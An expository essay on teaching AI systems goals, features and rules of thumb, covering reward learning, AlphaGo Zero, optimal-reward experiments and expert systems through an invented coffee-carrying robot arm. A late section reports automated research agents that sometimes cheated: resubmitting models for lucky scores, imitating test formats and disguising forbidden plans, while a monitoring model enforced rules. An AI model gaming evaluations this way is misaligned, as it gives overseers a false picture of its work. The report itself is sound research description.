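# Teaching AI systems features and rules of thumb alongside human values

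## What a person can teach a machine besides a goal

Value learning research tries to infer what people want from what they do, say or choose. The result is usually a reward function or a utility function, which assigns numbers to situations or outcomes so that a machine can pursue the higher ones. The online forum LessWrong traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey proposed giving a machine many possible utility functions instead of one, each with a probability. The machine would update the probabilities as it interacts with the world and act on the expected value across all the functions.

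Besides knowing what they want, people know which aspects of a situation deserve attention, and they know shortcuts that usually lead to good decisions. A machine can learn both from them.

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk with an open laptop on it. Its owner's goal is for the coffee to arrive without spilling. She can also tell the arm that closeness to the laptop matters, which is a feature it may not be measuring. And she can give it a rule of thumb, "go round electronics", which she follows herself without working out the odds each time. The example is invented, but the scene is a common one in robotics. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), Mehta and Losey gave an arm the tasks of staying close to a table, keeping clear of the space above a laptop and carrying a cup upright. In *Masked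 IRL* (2025), Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues had an arm deliver a coffee mug with a table, a laptop and a person in the way.

### The terms

A *state* is the machine's representation of the scene at one moment. Hwang and colleagues used 19 numbers: three for the position of the arm's gripper, nine for its orientation, and seven for the positions of the person, laptop and table top. An *action* is what the machine does next, here a small movement of the joints. A *policy* is the machine's way of choosing an action in each state.

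A *reward function* scores each state or action, and the machine tries to maximise the long-run total. If the machine is bringing coffee to a desk, the function might add points when the cup arrives and subtract points for spills. A *utility function* ranks whole outcomes by giving each a number, so late coffee and a working laptop could score higher than prompt coffee and a dead laptop. A reward function is one way to specify a utility function, because the rewards along a path add up to a score for the whole path.

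The *value function* is a different thing from either, despite its name. It gives the total future reward to expect from a given state:

V(s) = expected value of (r0 + γ r1 + γ² r2 + ...), starting from state s

Here r0, r1 and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines value for a particular policy, since the future depends on how the machine goes on to behave. Nobody has to supply value separately, because it follows from the reward function and the way the world works. A cup held above a keyboard has spilt nothing and may earn the same reward now as a cup above bare wood, but its value is lower because a jolt there would ruin the laptop.

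A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a situation that a decision may depend on, such as the distance from a robot's gripper to a laptop, the tilt of a cup or the length of a path. A *heuristic*, or rule of thumb, is a decision-making shortcut that usually serves the goal but does not define it.

The rule "go round electronics" stores the result of a calculation based on the owner's goal, so the arm need not repeat it. Suppose the arm spills coffee on one trip in fifty, whichever route it takes. Suppose also that a spill on the desk loses 5 points, a spill on the laptop loses 500, and the extra time for the detour loses 1. Going straight over the laptop then loses 500/50 = 10 points on average, and going round loses 5/50 + 1 = 1.1. If the cup is empty, the direct route loses nothing and the detour still loses 1 point, so the rule gives the wrong answer even though the owner's goal hasn't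 changed.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, built this kind of exception into one of their tests. The arm had to avoid the laptop when it carried an open cup but could ignore it when the cup was closed. An earlier method's input did not record whether a cup was open, so the method could not represent the exception and learned to avoid the laptop in both cases.

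### Writing the goal as a weighted sum

Much of the research starts from a simple form of reward, a weighted sum of features:

R = w1 f1 + w2 f2 + ... + wn fn

Each f is a measurement, and its weight w sets how much it counts and in which direction. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for a robot arm that brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet to a table. It scales every feature between 0 and 1 and subtracts a separate penalty for the effort a person spends pushing the arm. Hwang and colleagues simulated people whose preferences depended on five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, plus the orientation of the mug. Each weight could be 1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 different preferences, excluding the case where every weight is 0.

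The formula separates things that people mix together in ordinary speech. An owner who tells the arm to watch the laptop has added a feature, f. If she says that the laptop matters more than speed, she has told it something about the weights, the w's. The sum has no term for her rule of thumb. An engineer could add one by giving closeness to the laptop a negative weight, but the arm would then avoid laptops as a goal in itself, as much with an empty cup as with a full one.

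People do not always pick the option that scores best by their own standards, so researchers treat choice as noisy. If the owner sees two paths, A and B, the usual model is:

P(choose B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the two paths have equal rewards, the probability of choosing B is one half, and it rises towards one as B's reward increases relative to A's. Suppose the owner gives closeness to the laptop a weight of −3 and path length a weight of −1. Path A goes straight across, with closeness 0.9 and length 0.4, so R(A) = −3.1. Path B goes round, with closeness 0.1 and length 0.7, so R(B) = −1.0. She picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.1)), or about 0.89, so she would still send the coffee over the keyboard about eleven times in a hundred.

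A learner that works backwards from her choice can only partly determine her weights. Path B has 0.8 less closeness and 0.3 more length, so her choice favours any pair of weights for which 0.3 × (length weight) − 0.8 × (closeness weight) is positive. Her own weights meet this condition, but so do a length weight of +1 and a closeness weight of 0, which describe someone who prefers longer paths and doesn't mind how close the arm comes to the laptop. Her choice also gives no information about how much she values delivery, because both paths deliver the cup.

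Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the model beyond pairs. They treat a wide range of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, often unspoken. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × R), where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows very large, her choice becomes a strict constraint that no other option has a higher reward. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen between the path it was about to follow and the same path with a stop partway through. Bayes' rule then uses each choice to update the probabilities of all the candidate rewards, which puts Dewey's pool into practice.

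The model requires the right set of options, but the learner may get an unspoken set wrong because no one can observe it. Also, when the reward is a weighted sum, β and the weights enter the model only as a product, so choices alone cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones.

### Recovering a reward from people

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that earns a high reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward from behaviour. The owner guides the arm across the desk, and the learner treats her path as a choice from all the paths she could have taken. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use, a path with reward R has a probability of exp(R) divided by the sum of exp(R) over every possible path, and the learner adjusts the reward to make the demonstrated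 paths as probable as it can. No computer can list every path, so they estimate the sum from a sample. Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world to illustrate that one demonstration rules out more candidate rewards than one comparison does. The person has passed over many alternatives, including paths that never reach the goal, so the learner can infer that reaching it matters. Kaufmann and colleagues list serious limits: many rewards fit the same demonstration, the method needs a person who can perform the task well, the machine has difficulty outperforming its teacher, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

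*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, has people judge behaviour instead of performing it, and is best known as a way of fine-tuning language models. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two alternating phases. First, the system shows people pairs of behaviours, records which they prefer, and fits a reward model, typically a neural network, by making the recorded answers as probable as possible under the noisy-choice formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy against the fitted reward, and the new behaviour supplies new pairs to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating learning *what* to achieve from learning *how* to achieve it. Its case for the method assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate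 an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Hwang and colleagues point out that a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and that learning a single reward often takes thousands of comparisons.

Both methods assume that the person has a fixed reward function and deviates from it only at random. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a true reward function may not exist where judgement rests on subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, as in matters of taste. A more ordinary problem is that errors can come from habit. If the cup's owner always swings left because her old desk had a lamp on the right, her error is not random, and the weights will reflect a preference for the left that she doesn't have.

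Both methods also assume that the available features cover whatever the person is responding to. If a short hand-written list omits one of the person's concerns, the learner can mistakenly put weight on another feature instead. Raw sensor readings leave less out, but the learner then needs many demonstrations before it stops fitting coincidences. Telling it which features matter can greatly reduce that number. Hwang and colleagues had a language model read each instruction and mark which of the 19 input numbers were relevant, and penalised the reward model for reacting to the rest. In simulation, a method that used the same instructions without the marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations, on average, to do as well.

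Rules of thumb get less attention, at least in the standard account. Kaufmann and colleagues survey only work in which human feedback is the sole source of truth about the objective, which excludes reward shaping (extra reward that guides learning towards the goal) and feature engineering. They assign help that assists with a task without defining it to a neighbouring field, assisted reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable limit for a survey, but users don't separate their advice this way, and one system can use both kinds of help. Leike and colleagues note that a user with some insight into good behaviour can pass it on through reward shaping while the system learns her reward.

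### What different kinds of input reveal

Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback and propose using a variety of feedback types. The table below lists seven kinds of input for the invented case at the desk.

| Input | At the desk | About the goal | About features | About rules of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The owner guides the arm round the laptop | A lot: she passed over every other path | Names none; several vary together | Shows the detour, but not whether it is a short-cut |
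| Comparison | She prefers path B to path A | Which path is better; nothing on what they share | Only those on which the paths differ, without naming them | Very little |
| Correction | She pushes the arm away mid-task | The new path beats the old one | Changes several, some by accident | What to do here, but not how widely it applies |
| Evaluation | "Good" or "bad" after a trip | Whether the trip beat her expectations | None | None, unless she grades single moves |
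| Advice | "Left here" | Indirect: weights that would make left the best move | None by name | One piece of a policy |
| Explanation | "Coffee ruins laptops" | Why the laptop matters, seldom how much | Names one | The reason for a rule, and so when it lapses |
| Written rule | "Go round electronics" | Little, since the reason goes unstated | Names a category | The rule itself, usually without its exceptions |

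Evaluation is less direct than it looks. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so "good" after a clumsy trip may only mean that the owner expected worse. Corrections can include changes the person didn't intend. Losey and colleagues observe that someone who pushes the mug nearer the table may also tilt it. A learner that treats every change as intended will then adjust the weight on tilt too.

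*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that instructions and descriptions teach a machine different things. The learner in the study picks mushrooms whose worth depends on features such as colour. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, which is part of a policy. A description gives the worth of one feature, such as minus two for blue, which is part of the reward. A learner that takes an instruction literally picks at random when the named mushroom is not available, whereas the value of blue applies in every patch. Across all 84 patches in the simulation, instructions earned more when the learner had few choices to make before the speaker could step in again, and descriptions earned more when it had to act alone for longer.

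Pointing out a feature does not by itself teach a goal. Kaufmann and colleagues class "importance" labels as a supplement to other feedback, since a thing has to be important *for* something. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a person starts a robot arm above a laptop and moves it away, so that the learner acquires a measure of closeness. The learner needs other input to determine whether closeness is good or bad and how much it counts. A learner can also use different kinds of input in turn. In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tried, demonstrations were the best thing to ask for early on, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

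### One remark, three readings

Suppose the arm sets off over the laptop and the owner says "don't go that way". She may be expressing a value, that she does not want coffee near her laptop and would accept a slower delivery to prevent it. She may be reporting a fact, that the desk is uneven on that side and the arm will jolt. Or she may be speaking from a habit she formed at a desk she no longer owns. The arm does the same thing today in all three cases, so today's behaviour cannot show which she meant.

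Each reading of the remark implies different behavior tomorrow. If the remark expressed a value, the arm should change a weight and keep its distance from the laptop in any room of the house. If it reported a fact, the arm should leave its weights unchanged and avoid that stretch of desk, whether or not the laptop is there, until someone levels the desk. If it described a habit, the arm should treat the habit as at most a default, to drop once it has better information.

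Sumers and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that descriptive language can concern preferences or the world. Their model does not need to distinguish preferences from facts about how a move will turn out, because each decision lasts a single step and every description states how much a feature is worth.

Other work has made progress on the narrower question of which object a person means. Hwang and colleagues gave a language model short commands such as "Stay away", each with its accompanying demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The model's suggestions included the right reading 76.4% of the time. That is useful, but the test covered only six preferences, each about being near or far from a table, a laptop or a person, and included no statements of fact or habit.

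Ngui and colleagues study the same question through physical interaction. Dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path, changes its posture and moves it away from the table edge, so one drag has several possible explanations. They therefore hold the arm's motion fixed and let the person move the laptop. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of their models could identify the laptop as the relevant object from corrections to the arm. With edits to the scene, one model came close to the true feature. The researchers made these corrections and edits themselves, so it is unknown how well ordinary users would do.

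A system can know which object matters to a person without knowing why. An owner who slides her laptop aside may be protecting it or clearing the only level strip of desk. The system could remove the laptop and ask her again about the same route. Her objection should disappear if she was protecting the laptop, but remain if the uneven desk was the problem. Habit is harder to identify this way, because she may well repeat the objection with or without the laptop and give a good reason each time.

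## Deciding whether to teach rules or only the goal

Designers who cannot tell whether an owner's remark expresses a value, a fact or a habit can simply ignore the rule, learn only what she wants the arm to achieve, and let the arm find its own way to achieve it. There are good theoretical reasons for doing this, and it famously succeeded in the game of Go. Both the theory and the success depend on how much the machine can compute and practise, and on how well someone has specified the goal.

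### The case for the goal alone

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to recover a reward from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They gave the usual argument for concentrating on the goal, which is that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition ..." (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

A reward is more succinct than a policy. Suppose an engineer divides the desk into 100 squares, the gripper and the laptop can each be at any square, and the cup can be open or closed. A policy has to give a movement for each of the 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 situations. The reward needs only three numbers: the penalties for a spill on the laptop, a spill on the desk and extra time.

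Transfer matters more in practice. In the earlier example the arm spilt coffee on one trip in fifty, so the direct route lost 10 points on average and the detour lost 1.1. If the owner fits a steadier motor and the arm spills on only one trip in a thousand, the direct route loses 500/1000 = 0.5 points and the detour loses 5/1000 + 1 = 1.005. An arm that has learned her reward can recalculate and switch to the direct route without further teaching, while one that has copied her route or her rule keeps taking the detour.

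However, only the right reward transfers this well. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a learner may pick one that works perfectly at the first desk and badly at the second. Working out a policy from the reward may also take most of the effort. In Go, for example, the goal can be stated in one sentence, but people have spent thousands of years learning how to achieve it.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues from the history of AI that features and rules of thumb are best left for the machine to work out. He says researchers build in human knowledge because they treat computing power as fixed, when its cost keeps falling exponentially. In his account, this knowledge always helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. The methods that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov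 in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's argument is about knowledge of how to succeed. In all of his examples, everyone already agreed on what counted as success, such as a won game or a correct transcript. His argument gives reason to be wary of the rule "go round electronics", and also of hand-built ways of detecting a laptop in a camera image, since he thinks researchers were wrong to build in edges and similar visual features. But no amount of computing will reveal that the owner cares about her laptop if nothing in the data reflects it. Human knowledge also helps in the short term, which is when most people have to get a machine working. Sutton puts the long run at slightly longer than a typical research project.

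### AlphaGo Zero and the conditions that favoured it

The best-known success without human examples is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, give the motive that human knowledge may be too expensive, unreliable or unavailable for some problems. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, adds that even reliable human data may limit what a system can achieve.

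The program starts from random play and learns only from games against itself. A neural network looks at the board and gives a probability p for each move, along with a prediction v of who will win. Before each move, a search uses the network to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, and this produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules give a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

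loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second pulls the network's choice of moves towards the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small so that the network does not fit noise in the data. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to copy.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo Lee had learned partly from human games, but it also had an older design, so the score doesn't show how much the human games mattered. On the Elo scale of playing strength, a 200-point lead gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning. When Silver and colleagues compared designs on identical training data, a newer type of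 network added over 600 points, and combining two networks into one added around another 600.

Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the human contribution. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. That network only imitated people, whereas AlphaGo Master could also improve by playing. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started training on human games and kept hand-crafted features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. This suggests that human input can hold a strong learner back, although it doesn't separate the effect of the games from the effect of the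 features.

Go is a favourable case for several reasons, most of which appear in the researchers' list of what they supplied. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves without error. The researchers also gave it the legal moves, an exact scoring method, a network matched to the board's grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. It was already clear what winning meant, but the researchers still had to adjust the goal. Human scoring rules are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the program trained under a different scoring system from the one used in its matches.

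Practice was also fast and harmless. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and the random moves it started with did no damage. If the coffee arm needed as many trips, at 30 seconds each, it would have to work for more than four and a half years without a break and, at one spill in fifty, would spill coffee about 98,000 times. A simulator would help, but someone would have to build it and model the liquid, the desk and the people accurately. Self-play also suits a contest between two opponents better than a game such as Diplomacy, in which a player has to cooperate with people who have their own conventions.

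Human knowledge can save time even in Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a program that learns by self-play but also receives some inputs designed specifically for Go. Without these inputs and a few related optimisations, training took 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The comparison covers a run of about two days, so it is evidence of the short-term gain that Sutton concedes, but it doesn't show whether the inputs would eventually become a hindrance. They might still be worth including to reduce computing costs.

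### When a different reward serves the goal better

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward for two jobs. The reward evaluates behaviour on the designer's behalf, and it also guides the machine while it learns. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated these jobs and asked which guiding reward would lead a particular machine to do best by the designer's own measure. They define the *optimal reward* as

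r* = the reward r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the history of what the machine does over its lifetime while it learns from r, and F is the designer's score for that history. The expectation also averages over the environments in which the designer wants the machine to work. The designer's own reward is one of the candidates, so the best candidate scores at least as well as it does, and possibly better.

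In an experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), teaching an agent more than the goal worked much better than teaching it only the goal. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid, where walls separate three dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors and stays there until the bird finds it. The bird can see where it is and whether it is hungry, but it can't see the worm until it stands on the same square. It also doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and the obvious reward is 1 for each worm and 0 for everything else.

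The alternative reward adds a bonus for variety:

R = 0.147 × (has just eaten) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

In this formula, c is the number of time steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is close to zero for an action it has just taken there and approaches 0.989 for one it has not taken there for a long time. Sorg and colleagues chose the form of the bonus themselves, because they expected it to encourage systematic exploration, and then searched by simulation for the two weights that led to the most worms. The table gives the average results, with the last column calculated from the rates.

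| Bird | Worms eaten per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from the designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Learns from the reward with the variety bonus | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of the corridors it has checked and plans with that knowledge | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird that learned from exactly what its designer wanted did far worse than one that moved at random. This was probably because, after its first meal, it kept returning to the only place it knew worms could be, while the next worm was in another corridor. The variety bonus made it search elsewhere. A bird that could remember where it had been would have learned to do this without the bonus.

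The advantage depends on the machine's limits. In a companion experiment in the same paper, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With no planning, both rewards led to random behaviour. At intermediate depths the extra reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere on the grid, no other reward could improve on the designer's own. This fits Sutton's account, in which such knowledge helps until there is enough computing power to do without it, though a designer still has to know when that is the case.

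A good guiding reward may also work in more than one environment. Sorg and colleagues tested a simulated bird in one world with a dark room, where it could not tell two positions apart, and in another with a fan that blew it backwards. In both, the best rewards included a penalty for going where the bird's predictions kept failing and a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. One set of rounded weights for the penalty and bonus achieved 99% of the best possible result in the first world and 97% in the second. The penalty amounts to "avoid places you cannot predict", a decent rule of thumb for a machine with a poor model of its surroundings.

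The researchers supplied the ingredients of each reward and a computer tuned the weights, so none of the birds learned a rule from a person. The experiments therefore show that a limited machine can benefit from a reward that differs from the goal, but not whether people can supply good ones unaided. Tuning can also take a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 candidate rewards in one small grid world. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a search that needs less computation and adjusts the reward gradually during the machine's lifetime. All these methods need the designer's true measure to judge the candidates, so a person who can't write that measure down can't use them to tune the guiding reward.

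### Rules that depend on the past

Teaching only the goal also assumes that a reward can express it. Most reinforcement learning uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, not on how the machine got there. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no such reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has one and construct it if it does.

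*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the three ways Abel and colleagues let a person specify a task. She can name a set of acceptable policies, rank some policies above others, or rank some sequences of states and actions above others. No Markov reward can rank one policy above another if they differ only in a state that neither ever reaches, because both earn the same reward. An engineer might reasonably disregard this limitation, since the two policies behave identically in use.

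Ordinary instructions can cause more trouble. Take another invented case, in which the arm carries a full cup out and an empty one back, and can pass to the left or the right of the owner's papers. She doesn't mind which side it uses, provided that it comes back on the side it went out on, so that she can work on the other. Let a be the reward for the outward trip and b the reward for the return. If the state on the return trip does not record the outward side, the four possible policies earn these totals:

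- left then left: a(L) + b(L)
- right then right: a(R) + b(R)
- left then right: a(L) + b(R)
- right then left: a(R) + b(L)

The first two policies are acceptable and the last two are not. But the first two totals have the same sum as the last two, so no choice of numbers can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. An engineer could reward the left side on both trips, and the arm would then behave acceptably. But it would also favor the left, a preference the owner never expressed, and this would cause problems when she leaves a pile of books there.

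*Norm inference* means trying to infer rules of this kind directly from people's behaviour, instead of inferring a reward. Cases like the two trips seem to call for it, but a good reply is that the difficulty comes from the state and has little to do with rewards. If the engineer adds one bit of memory recording which side the arm took on the way out, a reward for matching sides is easy to write, and norm inference becomes reward inference with memory.

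The reply is mathematically correct, but someone still has to decide what the machine should remember. Each yes-or-no fact about the past doubles the number of possible states, so ten such facts multiply it by 1,024. A learner that has to discover which facts matter will need far more examples. With the owner's rule, it knows from the start that the side it took on the way out matters. Abel and colleagues list rewards that depend on history among the questions for future work, along with cases in which the person setting the task does not know how the learner represents the state. Most users do not know this. An owner who asks for the same side both ways has no idea whether the arm records its last trip, and it would be odd to expect her to find out.

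### Final values and working rules

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes between ambitious and narrow value learning. In ambitious value learning, an AI system tries to learn a person's final values, the things she wants for their own sake, whereas in narrow value learning it tries to learn her subgoals and instrumental preferences, the things she wants because they help with something else. For example, wanting to keep coffee away from her laptop is an instrumental preference. She wants the laptop to work so she can finish a report, and she wants to finish the report for further reasons that might take her a long time to explain.

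A coffee-making robot arm can do very well with narrow value learning, which covers its owner's subgoals and instrumental preferences. Its mistakes show up quickly, the owner can correct them, and nobody will ask it to act on her deepest aims in circumstances she has never imagined. A system that had to do that would need ambitious value learning, which tries to learn those aims themselves, because instrumental preferences may no longer apply when circumstances change. It would also need much better evidence, since most of what people do in a day reveals their subgoals rather than their deepest aims.

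The danger is that a learner will mistake a rule of thumb for a goal, as the arm would if it avoided laptops even when its cup was empty. Singh and colleagues saw a simple version of this in another simulation, where an animal had to open boxes to get food. The designer counted only the food eaten. In one condition, the best guiding reward gave the animal 0.7 for having just eaten while both boxes were open, and 0.2 if it was hungry and had just opened one box while the other was open. Animals that learned from some of the other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time but ate less, because they did not take the time to eat. Those rewards gave too much weight to opening boxes, which is useful only as a step towards food.

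The opposite mistake, dropping a rule that should be kept, gets less attention. Suppose the owner also tells the arm not to reach across a visitor's face. A learner that treats this only as a way to prevent spills will drop it once the steadier motor makes spills rare. But she may have meant that reaching across people is rude, which a better motor doesn't change. The flexibility that made the learned reward attractive in the laptop case is a fault here. A system needs some idea of what a rule is for before it can revise the rule safely.

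Preferences are an incomplete record of a person's values. Suppose the owner shares her desk with a colleague and would choose to have the arm carry coffee over his laptop to save time. A learner that fits her choices will give his laptop a low weight, and it will be right about her preferences. She may still believe that the arm ought to keep clear, because the laptop is his and he hasn't agreed to the risk. A larger utility function could include this belief by also ranking outcomes by whether the arm respected other people's property. However, the learner would need evidence for the extra term, and her choices point the other way. It could find that evidence in a rule she would endorse if asked, or in her reasons for it.

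### What people add when machines find the methods

Go programs find their own methods within a game that people have fully specified. Language models can now do something similar with research, which raises the question of whether human advice about method is still worth collecting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's language model, worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way of training the faulty model, wrote up the proposal before seeing any results, and ran the training for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours.

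The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model scores 0.4 before training and 0.7 after, the method has closed (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or half, of the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

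Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method, found after an average of 6.4 hours of searching, beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and so includes some luck. The result is fair evidence that cheap, repeated trials can outdo a single considered proposal, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour paid to the human researchers. It is much weaker evidence of how the same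 people would have done with the same number of attempts.

A second experiment bears more directly on whether to teach methods. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from one of the human experts' ideas, and told the agents to try the idea faithfully before changing or abandoning it. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction, with no detectable difference between the two groups.

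Both groups of agents drew on human knowledge, though, because they read the same published research first. When Chen and colleagues removed the reading stage from a run on caving in to users, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. In the main experiments, 98% of the methods for that failure had the model learn from its own corrected answers, an approach that builds on an earlier paper by human researchers. The study therefore suggests that one more idea from an expert adds little to a system that has already read what the experts published, but a coffee arm has no such research to draw on.

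People also supplied the goal. The researchers needed several tests from different sources to measure it, because training against just one produced no improvements that carried over to others. They hid another test from the agents as a check, and for all ten failures the top-ranked method outperformed the untrained model on that test too.

The agents also had to follow rules about their methods. They could not use test data, copy the behaviour of a stronger model or have a larger model write the training material, and a second copy of Claude read their code to enforce this. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck, and in others it imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan. If the only instruction had been to raise the score, higher scores obtained in these ways would have counted as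 success. Such rules remain useful however capable the agent is, because they protect the accuracy of the score that guides its search.

All ten failures already had public tests, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Where nobody can yet measure success, an automated search has no score to improve, and people's judgement about which details deserve attention may be the only guide.

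### Choosing what to teach

The evidence favours teaching rules in some circumstances and the goal in others, and a single project can face both. Because the coffee arm has little data and a modest computer, its owner has reason to teach it her rule. But she may rearrange her desk every month, which is a reason to teach it what the rule protects. She can teach it both, and have it follow the rule only until it has enough experience to judge a route by its likely results. Developers of language models weigh similar considerations when they choose between written rules and the model's own judgement.

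High stakes should count for more than savings in computing time, because slow learning costs money but further training cannot repair a ruined laptop. High stakes also require better evidence that the rule is sound, because a bad rule in a dangerous setting does harm every time the machine follows it. The middle column of the table applies only if someone can state or measure the goal. Otherwise, teaching the goal alone is not yet an option.

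| Circumstance | Favours teaching only the goal | Favours teaching features and rules as well |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The machine can practise cheaply and almost without limit, as in Go | Each trial takes real time, materials or a person's attention |
| Computing time | The machine can plan as far ahead as the task requires and keep track of what it has seen | Its planning stops short of the reward, or it forgets where it has looked |
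| Stakes | Mistakes during training do no harm, and a reliable test can catch a bad policy before use | One early mistake could be serious, or a high score might reward forbidden means |
| Stability of the setting | Conditions change often, so old methods fail while the goal stays the same | Conditions stay close to those in which people learned the rule |
| Quality of available experts | Experts are scarce, disagree or perform below the level that the machine could reach | Experts have a good record on this task and know things that the machine's data and tests leave out |

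## Getting working knowledge out of people

An owner who decides to teach her robot arm a rule still has to put the rule into words. Researchers discovered how hard that can be in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built *expert systems*. These programs imitated a specialist's judgement in one narrow field by applying rules the specialist supplied.

### Knowledge engineers and the bottleneck

In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that the power of these programs came mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from their methods of reasoning. Sutton drew nearly the opposite conclusion four decades later. Most of the specialist knowledge consisted of good guesses and good practice that no textbook recorded. A *knowledge engineer*'s job was to get it from the expert, write it in a form a program could use, and test the result.

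PUFF, a program from Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests. The engineers worked through 100 patients' cases with a lung specialist and ended up with 55 rules. Under one rule, there is strong evidence of emphysema (0.9, where 1 means certain) if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild diffusion defect, and two measures of lung volume above set levels. As the engineers added rules, they ran more cases, and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far sometimes surprised or frustrated the specialist. On 150 new cases, PUFF and the specialist agreed about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how closely they had to match on severity. All this took less than 50 hours with the specialist and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering.

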